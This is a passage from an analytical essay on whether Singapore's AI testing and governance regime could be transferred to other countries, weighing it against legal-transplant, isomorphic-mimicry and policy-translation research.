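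Companies can also spread the practice themselves. If a multinational bank develops chatbot tests in Singapore, it can also use them at its offices in New York and Frankfurt. Singapore's regime would then change what firms do in countries that have not adopted it.

### What Mastercard and Standard Chartered say they gained

Mastercard's experience comes from an earlier Singaporean sandbox for privacy-enhancing technologies, which it joined in 2023. The company explored whether it could share information between countries using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Derek Ho, its deputy chief privacy officer for AI, told Andrews that the sandbox let the company consult many of the parties involved in regulation at once. He said this produced useful insights, sped up the process and left written examples for others to refer to. The findings became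 a significant part of a white paper Mastercard published in 2024.

Ho also praised Singapore's use of NIST and ISO standards because it lets a company apply one set of controls in many countries. This supports the claim that multinational firms carry their practices across borders. But the benefit comes from Singapore's decision to follow standards that others wrote, so it doesn't show that another country could borrow from Singapore.

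Standard Chartered, a British multinational bank, took part in the AI assurance pilot, in which an independent firm tested one of its generative AI applications. Mohammed Rahim, a group chief data officer, said the exercise let the bank compare its approach with those of outside parties and evaluate the language model systematically. In autumn 2025 the bank was still running the application as a pilot while it acted on what it had learned. This is a small piece of evidence that testing changed what the bank did, but Rahim did not say what the testers found or what the bank changed.

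Both companies have reasons to speak well of Singapore's programmes. MAS regulates banks in Singapore, so Standard Chartered has little to gain from criticising the authorities in public. Mastercard is working with MAS on common ways to identify AI agents that make payments, according to Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). Companies also like customers to know that outsiders have tested their products. Rahim said that the bank had worked with IMDA before and expected the project to go well, so it was not a sceptical participant. The testimony is most credible on practical details, such as the chance to consult several parties at once, and is much weaker evidence on whether the sandboxes make products safer.

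A federation might also struggle to offer the benefit that Ho valued most. If national agencies, regional governments and private litigants can all affect whether a product is lawful, a company can't consult them all in one programme. Rose's method would at least expose this problem early, because a good model of the sandbox would include the people companies meet there.

### What Singapore's ministers propose

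Singapore's ministers usually present their system as something to learn from. In London in November 2024, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said that global discussions take a long time, so Singapore acts when it can and hopes to provide "a useful reference point", as Thian reports in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. She went a little further in September 2026, when she told a forum during the United Nations General Assembly that solutions tried in Singapore could potentially work at a larger scale elsewhere, according to AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026).

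Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in the same ministry, was more precise two days later. He said that countries did not all need to regulate AI in the same way but should agree on a few practical matters, three of which Lee reports. Countries need credible and more consistent ways to evaluate what a model can do, especially if it could help with cyberattacks or biological research. They should agree on when a result is serious enough to require extra safeguards. They should also report incidents and share information, so that one country can learn from another's failures.

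A federation could accept all three and still decide which level of government does the work. The second requires somebody with the power to impose safeguards, but Singapore's own general guidance on AI is voluntary.

The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further in his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September. He called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, quotes him as saying countries should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". His wording was more tentative than the headlines, which described a proposal. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions for cooperation, like the UN's climate convention.

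Balakrishnan also suggested that an international institution might be needed to set common technical standards for AI, and cited the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. He compared common rules to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore. That same week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding government oversight of the most advanced AI models.

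These proposals would require more than Singapore requires at home, where most companies can launch an AI product without testing it, so they are poor evidence that other countries could adopt Singapore's present regime. They do fit Singapore's interests as a small state. In the same speech, Balakrishnan said that small countries are in danger when power alone decides disputes, and that shared rules restrain the powerful, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026).

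### The AI Playbook for Small States

Singapore has also written advice for other small states. In September 2024 Teo launched the AI Playbook for Small States, which IMDA developed with Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation. According to IMDA's *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)*, the project drew on members of the forum, which Singapore started in 2022 to help small states with digital policy. The Playbook combines advice on developing, using and governing AI with a collection of members' practices, and IMDA intends to update it from time to time.

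The Playbook is closer to Rose's method than to a template for copying. According to the AI Verify Foundation, it covers problems that small states share, such as shortages of money, data and skilled staff, and recommends practical testing tools such as AI Verify. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*, a law firm's summary, adds that the Playbook encourages governments to use regulations they already have. A ministry with ten officials could follow that advice without setting up a new agency.

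However, the examples in the summary are about using AI, such as for farming in Mauritius and tracking disease in Rwanda. They show that small states can exchange practical experience, but not that any of these states has made Singapore's testing arrangements work. The Playbook is also not intended for large federations, so even success in the countries it is written for would not show whether the arrangements could work where powers are divided between national and regional governments.

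### Two different instruments called sandboxes

Andrews cites a February 2025 report in which the Datasphere Initiative, a research organisation, found that 23 countries were planning AI sandboxes. These countries can't all be counted as followers of Singapore, because governments use the word "sandbox" for different things.

In September 2025 the US senator Ted Cruz proposed a bill to create an AI sandbox in which companies would receive exemptions from federal regulations in exchange for taking part. Singapore's sandbox grants no exemptions. A company that sells AI for reading X-rays would still have to follow all of Singapore's medical device rules, whereas under Cruz's proposal it could seek an exemption from a federal rule that hindered it.

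Singapore's sandbox therefore helps companies that do not know how to test their products, while Cruz's helps companies that find existing rules too restrictive. Their risks also differ. If Singapore's attracts few companies, the public loses the chance to learn from them but keeps its legal protections. Under Cruz's, an exception from a safety rule could expose people to harm if the company's own precautions failed.

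Federalism is also more of an obstacle to exempting companies from rules than to introducing them to testers. An American agency could make introductions without changing anyone's legal duties. But an exception from federal rules would not by itself free a company from state rules, so a company operating in many states might gain less than it expected.

A shared name can hide differences like these for a long time. Wolman describes research by Mossberger on enterprise zones, areas where governments offer incentives to businesses. Governments adopted the attractive label more than the content, and used it for a wide range of programmes. If Congress passed Cruz's bill and the American sandbox failed, the failure would be weak evidence about whether Singapore's could work in the United States.

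### What the view predicts

If the optimistic view is right, features of Singapore's regime will survive wherever officials study and adapt them carefully. How well officials prepare should then matter more than whether a country is federal, fragmented or adversarial. Australia's experience with Gateway reviews is consistent with this, because Victoria and New South Wales used the same British procedure differently within one federation. Other differences between the two states could also explain why their use of it differed.

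Researchers would have to measure how carefully each country prepared before they knew the outcome, or the prediction would become circular. They could record whether officials interviewed participants in Singapore, wrote down how the programme worked, and asked regional governments whether they would cooperate. The view would be hard to defend if well-prepared federations failed about as often as careless ones, or much more often than equally well-prepared centralized countries.

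The prediction is strongest for the free tools, which need the least from the government that adopts them. A sandbox and accredited testers should also transfer if the country has enough testing firms and companies willing to hire them. Close coordination with firms and the capacity to legislate quickly are less likely to transfer under Rose's own conditions, because both depend heavily on Singapore's political institutions. Officials who followed his method carefully might well leave out those two features and look for substitutes at home.

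## The view that the regime works only in its own setting

Sceptics doubt that officials can find substitutes at home for whatever a foreign programme depended on, as Rose's method assumes. They think Singapore's regime works because of the companies, courts, officials and habits around it, so a copy built elsewhere will either have no effect or have effects its importers never intended. Their theory comes from comparative law, where scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether a rule can move between countries at all. Their main statistical support comes from a study of countries that imported European law, mostly in the nineteenth century.

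### Can a rule move from one country to another?

The legal historian Alan Watson thought that rules move easily. In *Legal Transplants* (1993), first published in 1974, he disputed the common belief that a country's law is closely tied to its society. His cases range from ancient Near Eastern laws about oxen that gore people to Roman law in Scotland and English law in New Zealand. He explained the borrowing by the habits of lawyers, who prefer to argue from authority and find it in respected foreign systems. "Borrowing is much easier than thinking", he later wrote, as quoted in Bakardjieva Engelbrekt's *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*. Watson even held that a country could successfully borrow a rule while knowing nothing about how it worked at home. That goes further than Rose, who wanted officials to study the original closely.

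Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer, answered with *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997). In Legrand's view, a rule consists of words and the meaning a particular legal culture gives them. Legislators can copy the words, but lawyers in the new country will interpret them through their own history and training, so the country ends up with a different rule with the same text.

This could happen to AI Verify's checklist. Companies in two countries might complete the same item by supplying a document that names the employee who can switch the system off. In one country, managers might write the document to make sure somebody will act in an emergency. In the other, where companies expect lawsuits, the legal department might write it to limit liability, and the employee might never learn of the duty.

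Foljanty (2015), in *Legal Transfers as Processes of Cultural Translation*, calls both positions "quite extreme" and points out that Legrand never denied that legislators use foreign models. Watson replied in *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe* (2001) that he had long believed a transplanted rule differs from the original, and that a rule can have different effects even within one town. For example, a ban on possessing cocaine means different things to a petty dealer, a recreational user and the police.

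I think Watson wins this exchange, at least for practical purposes.

A rule can change somewhat in meaning and remain the same rule, since otherwise no rule could move even from one street to the next. A government that imports a checklist can accept some change of meaning as long as the checklist still helps to find faults. *Law, Language and Knowledge*, a later defence of the cultural view, takes up the anthropologist Lawrence Rosen's more useful question of how much of the surrounding culture has to move with a legal feature for that feature to work.

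### Teubner's irritants

Gunther Teubner, a legal sociologist, objected to the word "transplant" because it suggests that the new country must either accept the foreign rule or reject it, as a body does with an organ. In *Legal Irritants* (1998) he argued that an imported rule disturbs the receiving system, which reinterprets the rule and changes in response, often in unplanned ways.

His example is good faith in contracts. A European directive on consumer contracts brought the principle into British law in 1994. German courts had long used it to make contracting parties share information, cooperate and sometimes renegotiate when circumstances changed. These duties suited an economy in which companies dealt with each other for years and strong business associations coordinated whole industries. British companies depended more on short-term finance and had weaker associations. British judges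 had also called the doctrine "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

Teubner predicted that British judges would turn good faith into a limit on powerful companies that abused their position, rather than ignore it or use it as German judges did. He based this forecast on the differences between the British and German economies, and had no long run of British cases to test it against.

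An AI testing guide could have a similar unplanned effect. Suppose an American state publishes Singapore's starter kit for agents as voluntary guidance. A company's AI agent then harms a customer, who sues, and her lawyer asks why the company never checked its logs as the kit recommends. If judges treat the kit as evidence of what a careful company does, companies will feel pressure to follow guidance the state meant to be optional. They might also stop recording test results for fear that the next customer's lawyer will demand them.

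Teubner also offers a way to tell which rules will be hard to move. He built on the work of Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who placed legal institutions on a scale from those a country can fit almost like a spare carburettor to those that resemble living organs. Kahn-Freund thought ties to politics mattered most, and he criticised the import of American collective labour law into Britain. Teubner added ties to the economy, science and technology. A rule with tight ties to one of these will not work in a new country unless that part of society changes too. A loosely tied rule has a better chance of working, though people there will still interpret it differently.

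This is more useful than Legrand's argument to anyone choosing among the parts of Singapore's regime, because his argument applies equally to a piece of software and a parliament.

### How 49 countries received their law

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, asked whether the way a country first received its modern law affects how well its legal institutions work. Other economists had argued that which law a country adopted mattered most, and that English common law served investors best.

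Berkowitz and colleagues studied 49 countries outside the socialist bloc. Ten had developed their law largely themselves: Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland and the four Nordic countries in the sample. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad. They classed a transplant as receptive if the country had adapted the law to local conditions or its people already knew the law's basic principles. Eleven of the 39 met this test.

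Their explanation is that people who understand a law use it, and then want competent courts. Judges and lawyers can develop the law further through the cases that result. If people find the law strange, they settle their affairs some other way and the courts stay weak.

Japan and Colombia illustrate the difference. Japan reorganised its courts in the 1870s and introduced Western rules gradually through cases. Its early drafts of a civil code followed French law, but the final version relied mainly on German law and left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations, although this requirement was still common in Europe. They introduced it near the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed it. The legislative records contain no explanation for either change.

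To measure how well legal institutions worked, Berkowitz and colleagues built an index of "legality" from five scores for 1980–95. The scores covered the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, freedom from corruption, the risk that a government would seize property, and the risk that someone would repudiate a contract. Each ran from zero to ten, with higher scores for better institutions. Countries that did well on one usually did well on the rest, so the researchers combined all five using principal components analysis, which chooses weights so that one number captures as much of the variation as possible. Their index captured about 85 per cent of it.

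They then used regression, which estimates how much each recorded characteristic goes with a higher or lower score when the others stay the same. After they removed characteristics that made no measurable difference, their result was:

legality = 16.73 − 3.02 (unreceptive transplant) − 2.06 (French law) + 4.27 (OECD member)

Each adjustment applies only to countries that fit its description. The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a group of mostly rich countries. The standard deviation of the index, a measure of how widely countries spread around the average, was 4.32. Unreceptive transplantation was therefore associated with a fall of 70 per cent of a standard deviation (3.02 ÷ 4.32), and French law with a fall of 48 per cent of a standard deviation. As far as the data could show, receptive transplants did as well as countries that had developed their own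 law.

The statutes hardly differed. On an index of creditors' rights, the unreceptive countries averaged 2.58 and the originators 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance. The unreceptive countries had imported investor-protection laws, but their institutions protected investors badly.

### The estimate for Colombia

Colombia was an unreceptive transplant of French-style law, and its national income in 1994 was $1,400 per head. Berkowitz and colleagues estimated what that income would have been if Colombia had been receptive to the same law.

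1. A receptive transplant would have avoided the penalty of 3.02 points on the legality index.
2. In a second regression, each extra point of legality went with a rise of about 0.33 in the natural logarithm of income per head.
3. The two figures together imply a rise of about 0.995 in the logarithm, which multiplies income by e^0.995, or roughly 2.7.
4. Colombia's income would then have been about $3,785 per head, close to that of Mexico or Uruguay.

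By the same method, Colombia would have gained nothing from receiving English law badly. But the $3,785 figure is imprecise. The standard error that the researchers report for the 0.995 gives a 95 per cent interval from about $2,000 to $7,000. The estimate also assumes that better legal institutions make countries richer, although rich countries can more easily afford good courts.

### How far to trust the study

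Berkowitz and colleagues tested their result in several ways. When they reclassified Mexico, Portugal and Spain as half receptive, the negative effect of unreceptive transplantation grew slightly. When they moved Finland, Norway and the United States from the originators to the receptive transplants, the main estimates did not change. They also replaced the legality index with one for 1997–98, based on government effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption. Unreceptive transplantation was then associated with a score 87 per cent of a standard deviation lower, and French law with a score 35 per cent of a standard deviation lower. A statistical test rejected combining the three scores into one index, but the transplant effect also appeared when they analysed the scores separately.

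These checks don't test the definition of receptivity. Seven of the eleven receptive countries qualified through familiarity, among them Australia, Canada and New Zealand, where British settlers brought English law. The settlers also brought money, skills and trading connections, any of which could have produced better institutions. A government that wants Singapore's testing regime can't import a population that already understands it, so the relevant cases are the four countries that qualified through adaptation alone: Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan.

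The researchers also classified countries long after it was clear which had ended up with good courts, and hindsight can influence such judgements. They recorded no familiarity in Uruguay, even though it took its law largely from neighbouring Argentina, with which it shared a Spanish colonial past.

Singapore is also on the unreceptive list. The equations predict an income of about $1,700 per head in 1994 for a country with its classification, but Singapore's actual income was more than ten times that. Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan are in the same group. An average can hold despite some exceptions, but these are awkward for anyone who cites the study against borrowing from Singapore, because a state that received foreign law badly went on to build institutions that others now want to copy.

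The OECD variable causes a different problem. At the start of 1994, 18 of the 21 originators and receptive transplants were members, compared with only four of the 28 unreceptive countries. The regression therefore relies on seven exceptions to separate the effect of membership from the effect of receptivity. If unreceptive countries failed to join because their institutions were weak, as Berkowitz and colleagues suggest, then controlling for membership hides part of the harm. If membership mainly identifies rich countries, its large coefficient may reflect wealth. They reject the second possibility because membership had no separate link with income once they accounted for legality, although it did have one with the 1997–98 index.

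The finding that receptive transplants matched the originators is also weaker than it sounds, because a comparison of eleven countries with ten could easily miss a moderate difference.

Bakardjieva Engelbrekt raises broader objections to how economists have used comparative law. Two of them are that real legal systems are hard to assign to families such as "French" or "English", and that economists tend to treat a transplant as a finished event when the law keeps changing. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt aims these objections at the economists who ranked the legal families, and treats the transplant effect as a challenge to them from within. But Berkowitz and colleagues used the same families and usually judged each country by its first reception of foreign law, so both objections apply to them too.

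Even a perfect study of nineteenth-century codes would be only a rough guide to an AI testing agency. A commercial code affects everyone who trades or borrows, and courts take generations to work out what it means. A testing agency may deal with a few hundred companies, and a government can redesign it within a year. Berkowitz and colleagues class the United States, Germany and Switzerland among the originators, and Australia and Canada as receptive transplants, so the federations that might borrow from Singapore mostly have strong legal institutions already. The study did not examine how such countries cope with a single foreign institution, or whether federalism makes adopting one harder.

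Their point about demand applies to AI oversight better than their numbers do. A regulatory sandbox that no company wants to enter will fail for much the same reason as a legal code that no merchant uses.

### The local conditions behind Singapore's regime

In *Governing intelligence* (2025), Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde of Singapore Management University raise similar doubts about AI oversight. They think Singapore's collaborative approach may appeal to other governments, but call it "an open question" whether it would work in economies and societies of a different scale, with different regulatory cultures.

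Allen and colleagues are more pointed about Singapore's neighbours. In early 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance with principles much like Singapore's. They see Singapore's influence in the guide but warn that parts of the approach may not translate "well (or at all)" to other members, whose economies, resources and institutions differ greatly. Most of those members are not federations, so the doubt extends well beyond divided government.

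Several of the conditions Allen and colleagues describe would be hard to reproduce. Singapore is small and its officials prefer to decide by consensus. A 1991 official statement of national values includes "Consensus, not conflict". Allen and colleagues also think IMDA's dual role as regulator and promoter has probably helped it work with companies.

The regime also depends on Singapore's place in the world economy. Singapore imports most of its technology, and soft rules help it avoid conflict with the different regimes of the United States, the European Union and China. A country where the largest AI developers are based has less reason to accommodate other countries' rules, and may have more reason to impose binding rules on the companies in its jurisdiction.

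Public attitudes may matter too, but the evidence is thin. Allen and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 210 people in which over 67 per cent had used generative AI, and 69 per cent of those users described the experience as positive. They acknowledge that their explanations for this optimism are conjectural and warn that claims about Asian values are often vague truisms.

Their judgement is based on an informed reading of Singapore's documents and institutions, which they completed in 2024, before the assurance pilot began. They did not compare Singapore with a country that had tried its methods, so they can't say which conditions are essential. Unless those conditions are established first, blaming a failed copy on its "setting" is circular, just as blaming it on incomplete transfer is.

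### Which features should fail abroad

Teubner's distinction between tight and loose ties makes the sceptical view testable. The more a feature depends on Singapore's politics and business relations, the less likely it should be to work elsewhere.

Close coordination with firms would probably be the first feature to fail abroad. It relies on officials and companies that deal with each other repeatedly, and on a regulator that can also help a company grow. A large country with adversarial regulation could set up the same taskforces, but companies might send lawyers to them, and excluded competitors might complain of favouritism. Other countries cannot copy Singapore's capacity to legislate quickly, because it comes from the country's parliament and party system. A country with a fragmented government could name a single lead agency, but other agencies would still have their own powers and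 might ignore it.

Any government can announce voluntary testing, but if the sceptics are right, few companies will take part where officials lack close relations with them and cannot credibly threaten a law. The sandbox would probably also attract few companies, especially if they fear that a court could make them disclose what the testers found. Accredited testers depend less on the government, but their accreditation is of little use unless buyers, insurers or regulators in the new country trust the body that grants it.

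The free tools should transfer best, since software runs the same tests in any country. People may still use the results differently. For example, a purchasing department used to certificates might treat any completed AI Verify report as a pass.

Rose's followers would agree with much of this, including that coordination and fast legislation are hard to copy. They disagree with the sceptics about voluntary testing, the sandbox and accreditation, where careful officials might find local substitutes for what Singapore provides. In their transplant study, Berkowitz and colleagues found no measurable difference between originators and receptive transplants such as Japan, which adapted foreign law to its own conditions. This contradicts the claim that an institution works only in its own setting, but supports the more modest claim that an unadapted copy usually works badly.

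## The views that adopters copy appearances or rework what they import

Researchers who study isomorphic mimicry try to explain how a copy of a foreign institution can work badly and still keep its budget, staff and good reputation for years. Researchers who study translation are more hopeful, because they think that adopters change almost every policy they import and that some changes are improvements. Both groups expect an AI testing laboratory set up abroad to differ from the original, but they disagree about whether the difference is a loss.

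### Where the idea of mimicry comes from

An edible butterfly is safer if it looks like one that birds avoid. Biologists call this isomorphic mimicry, and sociologists borrowed the idea to explain why modern organisations look so alike. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force behind the spread of bureaucracy. They described three processes that make organisations more similar. Two of these, the coercive and the mimetic, are close to the coercion and imitation that help policies spread between governments. In the third, the normative process, members of a profession carry the same ideas from one employer to the next, so engineers who attend the same conferences might build similar AI laboratories for different governments.

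All of these processes can happen without evidence that the change will improve the organisation's work, though it may still do so. Three development researchers, Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, made the stronger claim that copying helps governments to keep failing.

### How a hollow copy keeps going

In *Capability Traps*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) asked how governments in poor countries could spend decades on reform, often with foreign help, and improve so little. Their explanation has four steps when applied to an AI testing office.

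1. A government wants to show that it is acting on AI. Useful test results would take years, so it opens an office that resembles a respected foreign one.
2. The resemblance wins trust. An organisation can earn legitimacy by doing its work well or by pointing out that its design has worked elsewhere, and a new office can only do the latter.
3. Money follows. Funders count what they can easily see, such as engineers hired, training sessions held and guidelines published.
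4. The pressure to perform fades. If the budget depends on looking right, the director gains little by starting a difficult dispute with a developer over access to a model, and the staff learn to follow procedures.

Mozambique's reform of its public finances is one of their main cases. The government rewrote its budget laws and introduced a modern information system. Mozambique then scored better than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on criteria designed by aid donors. But its average grade was a B on measures of laws and formal procedures, and a C on measures of what officials actually did. Internal audit was weak, and the government had little information about how state-owned companies and local services spent their money. Officials complained that the new system required management skills they lacked and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

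The gap between a B and a C is modest evidence of mimicry. A government has to pass a law before officials can follow it, so any reform in progress will probably score better on paper than in practice. Money also moved through the new system more efficiently than before, which would not have happened if the reform had changed only appearances. The officials' complaints are stronger evidence, because they were about a mismatch between the design and the people who had to use it.

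Pritchett and colleagues say a country is in a "capability trap" when its government's ability to carry out policies is low and improves very slowly, if at all. Singapore is their benchmark for high capability. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012), a later version of the argument, rescales a World Bank index of government effectiveness so that Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10. Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence. If it started at Somalia's level, it had gained 0.025 points a year, and at that pace it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. Across three such indices, the average for the 15 lowest-scoring countries was 672 years.

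They offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. The indices rest on subjective ratings, and the method makes recently independent countries seem to improve faster than older ones with the same score. The figures also can't show that mimicry causes the stagnation, since war and poverty could produce the same numbers. The large federations most likely to borrow from Singapore are mostly rich countries with many capable agencies, so they are not in capability traps. The four-step explanation might still apply to them, because a single office can be hollow even in a well-run state.

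Pritchett and colleagues accept that some copying is harmless or useful. Washing hands reduces infection even among people who don't know why, and countries don't need to reinvent a vaccine to use it. Singapore's free testing software is a similar kind of import. Copying is riskier when officials must make many separate judgements, such as whether a fault is serious enough to ask a company to delay a product.

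### Too much work too early

A weak organisation may also break if it has to do difficult work before it is ready. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing, and compare it to driving a heavy lorry over scaffolding mistaken for a finished bridge. The scaffolding collapses, and the builders have to start again.

In their account, an organisation's capability depends both on how well it works in ideal conditions and on how well it holds up under stress. Stress is highest when doing the job properly conflicts with an official's own interests. A customs officer who collects a low, uniform tax faces little stress. If the tax is high and has many exemptions, importers will pay well for a false classification, and a customs service that managed the simple tax may break down.

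An AI testing office could fail less dramatically. Suppose it has eight engineers who can each spend 1,600 hours a year on tests. At 100 hours a test, the upper end of what many testers spent in Singapore's pilot, they could examine 128 systems a year. The legislature then orders the office to approve all 1,000 AI systems that public bodies plan to buy. The engineers now have less than 13 hours for each system, so they begin to accept the suppliers' own results. Suppliers notice and take less care over those results. If the office later hires more engineers, it will have to break the habit of relying on suppliers' results as well as clear the backlog.

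Governments usually respond to such a failure by writing a better policy, training the staff, spending more money or setting up a separate project with its own experts. None of these helps if the office still has far more work than it can do, and a successful separate project may cost too much to extend to everything else. Cutting the office's duties would help, but few ministers want to announce that a new AI office will do less.

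There is less evidence for premature load bearing than for slow improvement. Pritchett and colleagues draw curves that show performance collapsing once stress passes a certain point, but they call the shape a conjecture. Their argument is a good reason to start an office with a few tasks, though it doesn't establish how many would be too many.

### Copying that worked

Philipp Krause of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, objected in *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013) that governments copy each other all the time, often successfully. In the late nineteenth century Japan modelled its post on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's, then did the hard work of adapting them to local conditions. Krause argued that governments rarely know exactly why a foreign institution works, so copying a good performer is a reasonable way to begin.

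Krause separates this adaptive copying from two other kinds. In insincere mimicry, a government adopts a reform it doesn't want because donors will pay for it. This wastes the donors' money but may suit the government. The third kind, "institutional ventriloquism", happens when a government is too fragmented to act as a single body, and outside advisers design and carry out reforms in its name. He cites a study of eight countries recovering from conflict, in which seven tried to introduce multi-year budget plans and only one succeeded.

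Krause's warning about fragmentation applies somewhat differently to a rich country whose agencies are individually strong. Outsiders are unlikely to run its AI policy, but its telecommunications ministry might copy Singapore's tools, its industry ministry a British laboratory, and its security agency an American design. Each would have a foreign partner and a respectable programme, but developers might still refuse to give models to any of them.

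His examples are mostly successes, and he admits that nobody quite knows what separates countries that adapt well from those that don't. The examples refute the claim that copying always fails, but a minister can't use them to predict whether a particular copy will work. Terence Wood, then a doctoral student, raises a related objection in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011). Health and education have improved in many countries whose governance scores barely moved, so Wood suggests that imperfect copies may still let a state function well enough for some progress.

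### Stone's account of translation

Diane Stone goes further than Krause and questions whether anyone should expect a faithful copy. Stone prefers the word "translation" to "transfer" because importers interpret and alter a policy as they adopt it, and continue to do so afterwards. Consultants, think tanks, law firms and professional associations also change the policy before it reaches importers, so a ministry that learns about Singapore's sandbox from a law firm's summary is already working from the firm's version.

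Stone expects most adopters to do what Dolowitz and Marsh call combination, which she calls bricolage, French for tinkering. Her example, drawn from research by Martin de Jong, is China, where officials have gradually selected foreign and domestic ideas and attached them to existing institutions. If a government built its AI oversight this way, it would make little sense to ask whether Singapore's system had transferred successfully, since nobody had tried to transfer it whole.

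Such mixtures can look like failures when judged against a poor benchmark. Stone points out that Asian governments had adapted selected European ideas to their own purposes. But European scholars often judged regional cooperation in East Asia by whether it had produced legal institutions like the European Union's, and by that standard it had achieved little.

Mistakes also have a different meaning in this account, because a policy's unexpected results may show officials something about their own country that no study visit would have revealed. Suppose a national AI office invites hospitals into a sandbox and none apply. Staff discover that regional health departments control the contracts, and they redesign the programme around those departments. Someone comparing the programme with Singapore's sandbox would record this change as a departure from the original, although it made the programme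 work.

### Negative lessons

Governments also study foreign policies and then reject them or do something different. Stone calls this negative lesson-drawing and complains that researchers have neglected it. One of the few studies she cites, by Mary Illical and Kathryn Harrison, found that Canadian policymakers looked at thirty years of strict American regulation of endangered species and moved towards a law that favoured voluntary conservation.

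Negative lessons are hard to find because a decision not to copy seldom produces a new agency or statute. Illical and Harrison found that positive lessons tend to dominate while an issue is reaching the political agenda, and that campaigners use both kinds once adoption is at stake. Negative lessons can be as badly informed as positive ones. For example, a company that opposed compulsory AI certification could cite an expensive foreign scheme with few customers, whether or not the scheme's problems would occur at home.

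### Whether translation leaves room for failure

Stone goes too far in concluding that talk of "failed policy transfer" should be abandoned, as her own examples show. She describes how the World Bank moved away from imposing the same economic reforms on every country and put more effort into persuading local leaders. It could correct its approach because people had judged the earlier programmes to be failures. Likewise, Canada could draw a negative lesson from American law only by deciding that something about it was worth avoiding.

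Stone's discussion of civil service reform in the European Union shows the danger more clearly. Some new member states reversed or redirected reforms after they joined, when the European Commission could no longer penalise them. Stone accepts that this might suggest failure, but says that translation makes constant change and negotiation normal. If a reform's disappearance is only another stage of translation, no outcome could be evidence against the theory.

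To test the claim that change is learning, researchers need to look for evidence of learning separately from the change. An office that stops testing AI because its engineers have resigned has changed, but its staff may not have learned anything. Researchers could check whether officials noticed a problem, recorded it and changed the programme in response, and whether the new version then worked better.

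Stone recognises that some copying is empty, as when politicians borrow a policy to look modern or officials under pressure copy foreign models without much thought. She disagrees with Pritchett and colleagues mainly about what usually happens next.

### Telling a hollow copy from a young office

Researchers who suspect mimicry will find it hard to confirm early, because almost any new institution has a name and a budget before it has results. Pritchett and colleagues' advice makes this harder. They recommend avoiding premature load bearing, which means giving an institution demanding tasks before it can handle them. An office that follows this advice will deliberately do very little in its early years, and critics could mistake that for mimicry.

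Pritchett and colleagues report that a 1996 survey of rural schools in several Indian states found 48 per cent of teachers absent. The national government began a large school improvement programme in 2001, and enrolment and many buildings improved. When researchers returned in 2008, they again found 48 per cent absent. The second figure was very preliminary, but a comparison over twelve years is much better evidence of stagnation than a single poor score shortly after a reform.

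A hypothetical federal AI testing office shows how the tests of form, function and effect distinguish the possibilities. The office has a website, a director and six engineers. Its job under its founding statute is to test advanced AI models, but no developer has given it access to one and no law requires any developer to do so.

The office matches only part of the original's form. It exists, has staff and can spend money, but if the foreign laboratory it copied made written agreements with developers, the office lacks them even on paper. A researcher who checked each feature would quickly find this gap, which a count of countries with AI testing offices would not show.

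The office fails as a tester because it has tested no models. Pritchett and colleagues would want to know whether its budget is safe anyway, and Stone would probably ask what its engineers do instead. They might, for example, help regional health departments write contracts that require suppliers of hospital AI to hand over their test results. That work would be useful if the departments used the contracts, but it is a different function, and the office would still have failed at testing models.

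The office can't have changed any developer's conduct through testing. It may have changed what hospital suppliers do, and a researcher could find out by comparing regions that use its contracts with regions that don't. The office could also leave the country worse off than if it had never opened, because legislators who believe it already tests advanced models may reject a bill that would give someone the power to test them.

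These answers still don't show whether the office is hollow or just new. A researcher would also need to know whether it has asked developers for access, what they replied, and whether the director has told the legislature about refusals. An office that reports its own lack of access makes itself look weaker to try to gain a real function, which is hard to reconcile with mimicry. If an office had steady funding for five years and said nothing about access, its newness would no longer be a good explanation.

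### Evidence from AI that would favour each view

The best evidence would come from following a group of AI testing bodies that began without access to models, including some of the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. If most of them still tested little after five years but had kept their budgets, Pritchett and colleagues would have a strong case. If most had found useful work by routes that the foreign institutions they were based on never used, and their records showed that they changed course after noticing a problem, the evidence would favour the translation view.

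Funding offices differently could test whether rewards for appearance cause mimicry. Pritchett and colleagues favour a form of aid in which donors pay for agreed results, checked by a third party, and let the government choose its methods. A federation could fund one regional AI office according to how many verified faults companies repaired, and another according to the size of its staff. If the two performed equally well, rewards for appearance would be a poor explanation for hollow offices. However, an office paid per fault might look for trivial ones, which could distort the comparison. Wood doubts that such payments work in badly governed countries, where leaders may be unable to improve results however much they want the money. A poor result there might therefore be due more to politics than to incentives.

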